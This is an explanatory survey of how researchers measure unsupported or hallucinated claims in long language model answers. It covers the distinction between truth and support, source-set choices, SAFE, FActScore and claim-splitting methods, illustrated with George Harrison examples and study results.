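# Measuring ungrounded generation in long-form language model answers

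## What it means for an answer to be unsupported

Ungrounded generation is the part of a language model's output that the relevant source material does not support. To measure it, evaluators break an answer into claims, each a single statement that someone could check, and compare every claim with a source set. The source set is the material the answer is supposed to be based on, such as a document the user supplied or the web pages the answer cites. An answer is grounded if the source set supports its claims.

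A long answer can fail this comparison in two ways. It may contain one false statement among many sound ones, or it may contain nothing clearly wrong but consist mostly of statements that the source set neither supports nor contradicts. Researchers often call both "hallucination", the usual word for fluent model output that is false or has no basis. The first step in telling them apart is to separate whether a claim is true from whether the source set supports it.

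### Truth and support

A claim is factual if it is true, whatever the source set contains. A claim is supported if the source set states or directly implies it, and contradicted if the source set states something incompatible with it. Otherwise there is no evidence for or against the claim, which may still be true. The term "unsupported" commonly covers both contradicted claims and claims without evidence, so a count of unsupported claims alone does not distinguish between them.

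*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) summarizes the argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while an evaluator can detect hallucination by comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. An answer can be true but unsupported, or false but supported, and there are six possible combinations of truth and support in all.

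| | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Source: a paragraph with his birth date and the release date. | Sherlock Holmes has no real address. Source: a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street. | Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Source: a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*. |
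| **False** | A certain journalist won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. Source: the journalist's own blog post. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Source: the Hall's list of inductees, with Ma on it. | Zac Goldwin is a Conservative member of parliament. Source: a news article with no mention of any Goldwin. |

The hot-dog case is real and was described in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times report that the Miami Herald reprinted. The technology journalist Thomas Germain published a post about an invented championship. A day later, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of its search results, ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the win. An evaluator who checked only for support would have passed that claim. In the Yo-Yo Ma error, from the same report,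 the generated answer was wrong even though the page Google linked was right.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) use the Sherlock Holmes example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* to show that researchers would disagree about whether the answer is a hallucination. A summarization researcher might say it is because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might say it isn't because it is true. Support is a good stand-in for truth only as far as the sources are reliable.

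### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The distinction between contradiction and missing evidence comes from research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article lacked. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London. A summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which was an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he had held it. Another summary dated the election to 2016, a detail that was extrinsic but correct. The same summary also invented an MP named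 Zac Goldwin.

Later papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination more strictly. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. In their example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination. These definitions are now the usual ones. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate extrinsic hallucination with an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be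 accurate but does not appear in the reference text.

The two readings differ slightly. Maynez and colleagues class "former London mayor" as intrinsic because it reworks material from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, it would be extrinsic if the article merely fails to confirm it. Contradicted claims and claims without evidence therefore match the later definitions well but the original ones only roughly.

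The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed again. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that separates hallucination from factuality, judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as text that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. Readers of recent papers therefore have to check which sources each paper uses to define the term.

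Annotators in the 2020 study found extrinsic material in 63 to 72 percent of each system's summaries and intrinsic errors in 17 to 20 percent. They also found extrinsic material in 73 percent of the summaries that BBC journalists had written. Those summaries were the opening sentences of news stories, which often contain facts that the rest of the story does not repeat.

### Attribution to identified sources

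Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned support into a test that annotators can apply, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system must accompany a statement *s* with some parts *P* of a larger corpus, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer reads *s* as of a particular time, because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

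Answers rarely consist of statements that make sense on their own. In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was at its release, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The hearer cannot test that sentence without knowing who "he" is, so Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to what they call the explicature, a full paraphrase of what the sentence means in its context. Here the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A paragraph that says Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968 supports this, although the hearer has to calculate his age from the dates.

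The annotators first read the output without the source and judged whether they could understand it. They then read the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. A single unsupported span made the whole output fail. The standard deliberately doesn't test whether the output is true, so the hot-dog claim would pass. Its designers suggest measuring the quality of the source separately.

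AIS returns only yes or no, so it does not distinguish an output with a contradicted date from a page of statements that no source mentions. Both fail. Liu and colleagues propose a definition that does separate these failures, by labelling each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated reference. Under their definition, an output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false, so an answer made up entirely of unknown claims would not count.

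### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks "Who was George Harrison?" and the source set is the short Wikipedia paragraph from the AIS paper. The paragraph gives only Harrison's dates of birth and death, his nationality, his occupations (musician, singer-songwriter, and music and film producer), the fact that he became internationally famous as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and the title and date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). Here are two possible answers, with their claims numbered.

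**Answer A**

> George Harrison was an English (1) singer-songwriter (2), born on 25 February 1943 (3). He was the lead guitarist of the Beatles (4) and won international fame with the band (5). He also produced music (6) and films (7). His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* (8), which came out in November 1970 (9). He died on 29 November 2001 (10).

**Answer B**

> George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles (1) and came from Liverpool (2). He wrote "Something" (3) and "Here Comes the Sun" (4), and he studied the sitar with Ravi Shankar (5). His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* (6). He organised the Concert for Bangladesh in 1971 (7) and co-founded HandMade Films (8). He married Olivia Arias in 1978 (9) and later joined the Traveling Wilburys (10).

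The paragraph supports nine of the claims in Answer A and contradicts the release date. In Answer B, it supports claims 1 and 6 and offers no evidence on the other eight. Those eight are true, and many Beatles fans would recognise them, but comparing them with the paragraph cannot show that they are true. If claim 2 had Manchester instead of Liverpool, the verdict would still be "no evidence".

Answer A contains an isolated false claim, meaning a contradicted claim in an otherwise supported answer. Calling the claim false assumes that the source is reliable, since a source with the wrong date would contradict a correct answer. Answer B is a largely unsupported answer, meaning one with no evidence for more than half its claims and none contradicted. The threshold of one half is only a working definition, and 40 or 70 percent could also be defended. An answer with six claims without evidence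 and one contradicted claim has both kinds of problem but fits neither definition.

Real answers are often shorter and more mixed than these. The startup Oumi checked 1,609 AI Overviews against the passages they cited (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). The overviews made 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited passages supported 67 percent of them. About 39 percent of the overviews answered the question correctly with full support, while another 52 percent answered correctly but included at least one unsupported claim. We can't tell from these figures how many overviews resembled Answer B, because a single unsupported claim puts an overview in the second group and the totals don't separate contradicted claims from those that lacked evidence.

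### When the unsupported claims are true

The most practical reason to mind Answer B, even if all of it is true, is that the reader cannot confirm it from the sources at hand. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the Miami Herald report, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Accuracy can improve while this problem gets worse. Oumi ran the same 158 questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The share of correct overviews rose from 89 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that the test questions, which come from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, include wrong reference answers and do not reflect what people search for. Wrong reference answers would distort the accuracy figures more than the support figures, which do not depend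 on them, but unusual questions could affect both.

Checking answers also takes time. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses to questions about a set of documents, and warned that verifying responses against the documents may cancel out the tools' efficiency gains.

Another reason is that a true claim without evidence may be a lucky guess. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B small tables that were each missing one decisive value, along with a tool that could look the value up. Each table had two hidden completions, one that made a given answer right and one that made it wrong. In 21 of 64 cases the model gave a definite answer without the evidence it needed, and ten of these answers were wrong while eleven were right by accident. The near-even split follows from the design, so it doesn't estimate how often unsupported claims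 are false in ordinary use. An accuracy score would have credited the model with the eleven correct answers even though it had no grounds for them. When a checking program supplied the missing values, the model corrected all ten errors and kept the eleven lucky answers.

On this view, the fault is in how the claim was produced, so it remains even if the claim turns out to be true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes a similar view. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth, and lists unverified claims as one of four forms of bullshit.

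The opposing view is that true but unsourced content does no harm, and often helps, when the user did not ask for a sourced answer. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The generated summary added that he was European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which most readers would be glad to know. Maynez and colleagues also accept true additions that improve a summary.

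Studies differ on how often the information that summaries add to their sources is true. Maynez and colleagues (2020) found that over 90 percent of these additions, which they call extrinsic hallucinations, were erroneous. Cao and colleagues labelled individual names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by a newer model. Of those that the source articles did not support, 441 were factual and 421 were not, excluding details that appeared in the articles but were misused. Part of the gap is probably because annotators in the 2020 study marked each summary as true or false as a whole, so one wrong detail could cause a correct one in the same summary to be counted as erroneous.

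*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) provides more recent evidence for the opposing view. It describes a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites the relevant pages. A model judged whether the cited pages supported each answer. Among the multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 supported ones were correct, as were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. Withholding the unsupported answers would have cut accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537. However, the sample is small, and the benchmark scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so withholding answers could not raise accuracy. On free-form questions, supported answers were correct slightly more often (8 of 14) than unsupported ones (5 of 12).

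Bronder's and Chauhan's results are easier to reconcile than they look. The values missing from Bronder's tables were artificial, and the model could not have learned them elsewhere. Chauhan raises the possibility that the other model had memorized the papers during training. How much a reader should worry about missing evidence depends on what other information the model had, which the answer seldom shows.

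How much grounding matters also depends on the task. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, rates its importance as high for medical questions and low for creative writing. In a medical answer, even a true statement can be a problem if the retrieved text doesn't support it. Commey describes an answer about the side effects of aspirin that adds, correctly, that the drug helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The retrieved text does not mention this, so a patient could not verify it there, and a model that relies on its memory in this way could be wrong next time.

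Answer B is arguably better for someone who only wanted to know who George Harrison was, because it contains more information and no mistakes. But a user who had supplied the paragraph and asked for an answer based on it would have to look up eight of the answer's statements elsewhere. The choice of source set matters just as much, since the same answer would probably count as well supported if it were checked against all of Wikipedia.

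## Choosing the sources an answer is checked against

Before calling a claim unsupported, an evaluator has to specify which sources should have supported it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* treats this as the first step of any hallucination test. The usual choices are a document the user supplied, the passages a search step retrieved for the model, the pages the answer cites, the open web, and the model's training data. An evaluator can reach different verdicts on the same claim depending on which of these they use.

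In *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024), the language model Pythia 12B was asked about the Brisbane Broncos, an Australian rugby league club, and wrote that they "last won a premiership in 2006". Stolfo checked the sentence against the Wikipedia passages the model had received and against documents from its training corpus. The table below shows both verdicts and adds verdicts for the other three source sets. The supplied document and the cited page are invented.

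| Source set | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | An account of the club's first season, 1988 | No evidence |
| Retrieved passages | A Wikipedia passage that calls 2006 the club's most recent success | Supported |
| Cited page | The club's ticket page | No evidence |
| Open web in 2026 | Reports of the club's 2025 title | Contradicted |
| Training data | The five closest documents a search found, including one about a heavy defeat in 2006 | No evidence |

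The sentence was true until October 2025, when the Broncos won again. A checker needs the open web to find that it is out of date, and the retrieved passages to see where the model probably got it.

### Supplied, retrieved and cited sources

The simplest check is against a supplied document, because the model and the evaluator have the same text and nothing outside it counts. The FACTS Grounding benchmark, for example, requires answers based only on a long document. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document. A model that adds a true fact from memory has broken that instruction without necessarily inventing anything.

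When an answer draws on retrieved passages, the evaluator also has to decide whether to check it against everything the search found or only what the answer showed the user. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the Reddit Answers search tool, checks each claim against three separate sets of evidence. One set is the eight comments closest in meaning to the claim among those in the retrieved threads that did not appear in the answer. If only those comments support a claim, the system retrieved support for it, but a reader who checks the displayed sources will not find that support.

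Checking only the cited pages comes closest to what a careful reader would do, but it requires a rule for claims without citations, and studies use different rules. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) automatically marks these claims unsupported and also reports rates that exclude them. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) compares uncited text with all the sources cited in the conversation. An answer with few citations could score much better this way than if its uncited claims were automatically marked unsupported.

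### Wikipedia and the open web

A model that answers from memory has no document or citations to check, so evaluators check its claims against an encyclopedia or web search results. The breadth of these sources strongly affects how many claims lack evidence. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims in a sample of them. One article, by GPT-5-mini, described the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims, contradicted none and had no evidence on the other six. A curated set of websites supported five of those six.

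The same effect appears across the whole collection. The models started from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote one on each new subject it linked to, and so on. In GPT-5-mini's articles one link from the start, 94.0 percent of claims were supported and 4.0 percent had no evidence. Six links away, the figures were 56.0 and 43.0 percent. The share of contradicted claims never rose above 2 percent, while the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article fell from 100 to 51 percent.

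Saeed and Razniewski attribute the growing share of claims without evidence to outside sources that don't cover the obscure things the model knows. They also accept that some of these claims may be plausible inventions, which can't be told apart from real knowledge by the verdict alone. In a random sample of the GPT-5-mini articles, 68.4 percent of claims were supported, 1.2 percent were contradicted and 30.5 percent were without evidence. The low contradiction rate is weak evidence that the unsupported claims are true, because a source can only contradict a claim about something it covers. Leaving aside errors by the judge and in the sources, at least 1.2 percent of the claims are false, and the true share could be much higher.

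Studies disagree about how much it matters whether the source set is Wikipedia or the web. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, replaced Google with Wikipedia in its evaluation to save money and reported very little change. Its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with those from the original procedure, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods and found that switching the evidence source changed the results more than any of the methods did.

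Both findings could be right. A high correlation means that answers with many supported claims under one source tend to have many under the other, but the rates can still be far apart. The questions may also have contributed to the high correlation. *FactAlign* used LongFact, and Fan and colleagues observe that long-form benchmarks of this kind tend to ask about topics that the web covers extensively. The choice of source probably matters more for less familiar topics.

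Checking answers against the web raises two further problems. First, web pages change, so a repeated evaluation may use different evidence. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore stores complete copies of the pages with its benchmark. Second, the wording of the search affects which pages are found. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the name of the article's subject, so that the article cannot influence the evidence used to check it. *VERISCORE* (2024), a widely used evaluation method, enters the claim itself as the search query. This is more likely to find a page about the exact point, but it may also favour pages that repeat any mistake in the claim.

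### The model's training data

For answers from memory, *HalluLens* instead counts a claim as an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That has been false since the 2024 Games in Paris, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because the claim agrees with the training data. *HalluLens* also accepts any claim that some part of the training data supports, even a controversial one.

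The definition is hard to apply because developers rarely let outsiders search their training data. *HalluLens* therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. In its long-answer test, one model writes questions based on sections of Wikipedia articles, and the model under test answers them from memory. The evaluator splits each answer into claims and compares each claim with the five most similar passages from relevant Wikipedia pages. *HalluLens* leaves out web search because checking claims against current web pages would measure whether they are true today, not whether they match the training data. GPT-4o had the highest score of the 13 models, with 71 percent of its claims supported.

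Fan and colleagues share this view of hallucination but object to using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Even when a question comes from a Wikipedia article, a model may answer it with something it learned from a book or another website. Some of the 29 percent of GPT-4o's claims that Wikipedia did not support may therefore have had support elsewhere in the training data. Finding support for a claim in Wikipedia does show that the training data supported it, provided that Wikipedia was part of that data.

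The HalluHard benchmark prompts models to cite sources and treats a passage that the evaluator can verify as a sign that the model drew on that source. This avoids guessing what was in the training data, but it also requires a model to recall where a fact came from. People often remember a fact without remembering where they read it, and a model could fail the test for the same reason.

Evaluators can also avoid this problem by asking about things that do not exist. *HalluLens* includes such a test, with questions about, for example, an imaginary Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. No training data could support a description of the shop's stock, so the evaluator doesn't need a stand-in for the training data. However, the test only shows whether a model invents details about a subject entirely absent from its training data, and most long answers mix claims the training data supports with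 claims it doesn't.

Stolfo could search the training data of some models, including Pythia, because their developers had published it. Comparing every sentence with the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so Stolfo retrieved the five documents closest in meaning to each sentence. The search found no support for the sentence about the Broncos, but Pythia's training corpus includes English Wikipedia, so it probably contained a page with the date that the search missed. Stolfo acknowledges that such misses can happen but suspects that they are rare.

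### How SAFE uses search results

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the LongFact questions, is the standard way to check long answers against the web. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. It sets aside claims that are irrelevant to the question.
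2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query and reads the results. It then writes another query in light of what it has found, up to a total of five.
3. The search service returns snippets, the short extracts that Google displays under each result, and not the pages themselves.
4. The model reasons about the collected snippets and decides whether they support the claim.

SAFE labels a claim "not supported" both when the evidence contradicts it and when there is no evidence for it. Its source set is also much smaller than "the open web" suggests, because the model receives only a few lines from each page. Fan and colleagues point out that the snippet may leave out the relevant passage, which could be in a table, a footnote or a later section. In that case SAFE will mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also lead it to accept a false claim.

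*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example of each problem. One answer said that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support this, but the snippets did not make it clear, and SAFE labeled the claim unsupported. Some snippets also contained "Missing: career plays", Google's note that a page lacks certain search words, which may have contributed to the error. In the other example, repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

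*Give Me More Details* (2023), an earlier study, measured how often search snippets are enough to verify a claim. Fifteen people examined claims from a fact-checking dataset along with the snippets and the full documents. The snippets were enough to verify 46 percent of the claims and the documents 82 percent. However, the examiners found that 78 percent of the documents were not directly related to the claim. Even with the right document, a judge still has to find the relevant passage, and when the examiners had to work out the verdicts themselves, the gap in accuracy between snippets and documents was smaller than these figures would suggest.

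Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the pages it finds. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if it rates the evidence sufficient, and downloads a few web pages and PDFs in each round. It then checks the claim against the blocks of text closest to it in meaning, about 1,500 words in all. For the test, two postgraduate students labelled claims from answers to research questions and agreed on a consensus. SAFE matched the consensus on whether the cited content supported the claim for 81.8 percent of claims, and the new judge matched it for 87.9 percent. The two students matched each other for 92.5 percent.

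The sample was small, with slightly more than 120 claims from ten answers, and the difference between the two judges' scores amounts to about seven claims. The new judge also searches differently from SAFE, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of reading full texts. A third judge, an OpenAI model with web search, scored 84.9 percent. Research papers are a hard case for snippets because much of their detail appears only in PDFs, so the gap may be smaller for encyclopedic facts. The result fits the earlier evidence that snippets leave out too much, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

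### When shortened passages change the winner

Cochran's study shows how much damage incomplete evidence can do. It compared two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. The first retrieved passages from the papers once and wrote an answer from them. In the second, an agent browsed a wiki compiled from the papers in advance, then answered. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the wiki, wrote the answers for both systems and split them into 466 claims, 150 from the retrieval system and 316 from the wiki system. A judge, GPT-5.4, then compared each claim that had a citation with the cited text.

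The wiki system had a large advantage in the first results, but Cochran later found that the scoring script had cut off cited passages after 1,500 characters. The retrieval system's passages were typically about 2,500 characters long and the wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki system's 241. Cochran then reran the judge on the same claims with the full passages. In the table, "no evidence" replaces the study's label "unsupported", which means that the cited passages did not address the claim.

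| Cited claims | Retrieval system | Wiki system |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, passages cut | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Supported, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| No evidence, passages cut | 34.1% | 6.2% |
| No evidence, full passages | 12.1% | 7.1% |

The judge rated most of the remaining claims as partly supported. Because a judge's verdicts vary somewhat from run to run, Cochran also rescored the retrieval system with the passages still cut. That changed 19 of its 132 verdicts, whereas restoring the full passages changed 57. The missing text had made the retrieval system look as though it often went beyond its sources, but it had barely affected the number of contradicted claims, which rose from three to four with the full passages.

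The correction put the retrieval system ahead on supported claims, but that lead is doubtful too. Two people labelled a sample of 100 claims and agreed on 94. The corrected judge agreed with one annotator on 69 and with the other on 65, below the minimum of 70 that Cochran had set in advance. Both annotators labelled 78 percent of the retrieval system's sampled claims as supported. For the wiki system, one annotator's figure was 78 percent and the other's was 86 percent. The sample does not establish that either system is better.

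Fan and colleagues' judge also shortens its evidence, but it selects the text most relevant to the claim. Cochran's script kept the beginning of each passage, whatever the claim was about. This cut seems to have affected 14 claims most clearly, and for 13 of them, some key terms appeared only after the first 1,500 characters.

Even with the text restored, the two source sets were not equivalent. The retrieval system cited the original papers, while the wiki system cited pages that a model had written about them. A claim could match a wiki page and still misreport the paper if the page was wrong. Cochran did not measure how accurate the wiki pages were.

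### Support from unreliable sources

Complete passages don't help if the source is wrong, as the hot-dog championship in the previous section showed. Vykopal and colleagues tried to measure source quality as well. They asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They posed some questions as a fact-checker and others as someone who believed the claim. They used published website ratings to classify the cited sources as credible or non-credible, and a judge checked the claims in each answer against the cited pages.

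| Assistant | Supported by any cited source | Supported by a credible source | Supported by a non-credible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

Support from non-credible sources was rare on average but concentrated in particular answers. When Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, such sources supported about 60 percent of the factual claims in the answer. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had links to Russian propaganda outlets.

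Many websites have no credibility rating, especially those that cover local issues. On those issues, GPT-5's rate was 82.7 percent for any source and 63.9 percent for credible sources, but part of that difference may reflect missing ratings rather than bad sources. Subtracting one rate from the other is also unreliable because the judge assessed each category separately. For Qwen Chat's answers on health, the rate for credible sources was higher than the rate for any source.

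Stolfo's study found the opposite problem in an earlier generation of models, whose answers were often correct but poorly supported. It tested four families of open models on three sets of questions, with relevant documents provided for each question. An answer counted as at least partly correct if it contained one of the expected words or phrases. Stolfo then checked every sentence against both the documents provided and the training data. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, nearly half of the sentences in Pythia 12B's at least partly correct answers had support in neither. Even for Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, the figure was about a quarter.

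Some of those sentences probably had support that the search missed, or needed two documents together when the judge checked only one at a time. But annotators who reviewed 100 examples agreed with the judge in 98 percent of the cases it marked as correct but unsupported. When asked which bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas, in Mexico, Pythia 12B named the Pacific Ocean and the Gulf of California, as the answer key required, but incorrectly added in the same sentence that the Gulf connects the Pacific to the Atlantic.

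## Splitting an answer into claims, and what the split loses

Pythia's sentence about Cabo San Lucas named both bodies of water correctly but got the connection between them wrong. A single verdict on the sentence would hide either the correct part or the mistake, so most evaluations score individual claims instead. How the answer is split determines which parts the judge sees, and it also affects the failure rate, because the number of claims is the denominator.

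### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Most methods follow four steps, although some combine several of them in one instruction to a model:

1. Select the sentences that contain something checkable.
2. Remove any uncheckable parts, such as opinions, from those sentences.
3. Break what remains into single statements.
4. Restore any context that a claim needs to make sense alone.

We can check a third answer to the question "Who was George Harrison?" against the same short Wikipedia paragraph. The sentence about his confidence is made up for the example.

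**Answer C**

> George Harrison was perhaps the most spiritual musician of his generation. He was an English musician, singer-songwriter and film producer who became internationally famous as the lead guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. He recorded part of it in Bombay. The sessions there gave him the confidence to work without the band. His songs still touch people in ways that are hard to explain.

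The first and last sentences offer nothing to check, so they drop out. The other four yield five claims:

1. George Harrison was an English musician, singer-songwriter and film producer.
2. George Harrison became internationally famous as the lead guitarist of the Beatles.
3. George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968.
4. George Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay.
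5. The Bombay sessions for *Wonderwall Music* gave George Harrison the confidence to work without the Beatles.

The source supports the first three claims and has no evidence on the last two, so 40 percent of the claims lack evidence. A finer split would turn claim 1 into four claims (his nationality and three occupations), claim 2 into two and claim 3 into three. Claim 5 would become two: that Harrison gained this confidence, and that the sessions gave it to him. Three of the resulting twelve claims, or 25 percent, would lack evidence. The rate falls because the supported sentences in this answer contain more details than the unsupported ones. If the unsupported sentences contained more details, a finer split would raise the rate.

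### FActScore and the atomic fact

This way of measuring long answers goes back to *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who split biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They considered sentences too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

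An answer's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that the source set supports. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers. The formula weights every fact equally. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

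FActScore tested three systems on biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into individual facts, and annotators revised the split. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The share of supported facts was 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

These percentages match a denominator that includes the irrelevant facts. Some of those facts depended on an earlier unsupported statement, and others had nothing to do with the person. PerplexityAI often copied unrelated search results. Without the irrelevant facts, the three scores would be about 49, 65 and 85 percent. More than half of PerplexityAI's shortfall therefore came from irrelevant facts, and the rest from unsupported ones.

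Counting irrelevant facts as successes can inflate precision, the share of claims with support. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that answered at length.

### Keeping only checkable claims

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but many other answers don't. *VERISCORE* objects that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including comparisons such as one between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape. No source will support that comparison, so a harmless figure of speech lowers the model's score.

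*VERISCORE* extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. A model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes claims that make sense without that context. It ignores advice, fiction and opinions. Continuations of non-fiction books yielded 2.31 claims per sentence, while short stories yielded 0.03. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. However, the raters were instructed to favour checkable content and penalise the rest, which is the same criterion the method was designed to meet.

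*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) addresses a different problem, that a sentence can have more than one meaning. Its method, Claimify, selects checkable content, then looks for ambiguity, then splits the sentence into claims. One example sentence credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable farming at two companies, but does not make clear whether each company saw both kinds of progress or only one. If the surrounding text says that one company builds solar panels and the other helps farms save water, most readers would match each advance to one company, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that match explicit. If the context does not resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

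One study ran Claimify and three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to do the splitting each time. The DnD method uses a single instruction to split sentences and restore context.

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
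| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VERISCORE | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VERISCORE from the same answers. VERISCORE's claims were the most faithful, but they left out 44 percent of the checkable content. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and they used a model to determine which content was checkable. But they also reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97 percent of the labels for whether the claims covered each piece of content.

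Other manual checks suggest that the claims are usually faithful to the original answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 409 of 410 claims matched the answer, 13 needed more context and three more were missing. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, most often a slight change of meaning. Methods differ much more in what they leave out than in how faithful their claims are.

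### What never enters the count

The two sentences dropped from Answer C also had no support in the source. If an evaluator counted them along with the five claims, four of seven statements, or 57 percent, would be unsupported. That would make Answer C largely unsupported under the working definition, while the 40 percent rate for the five claims alone does not. If vague sentences are excluded, an answer with one supported fact and nine vague sentences would have a failure rate of zero.

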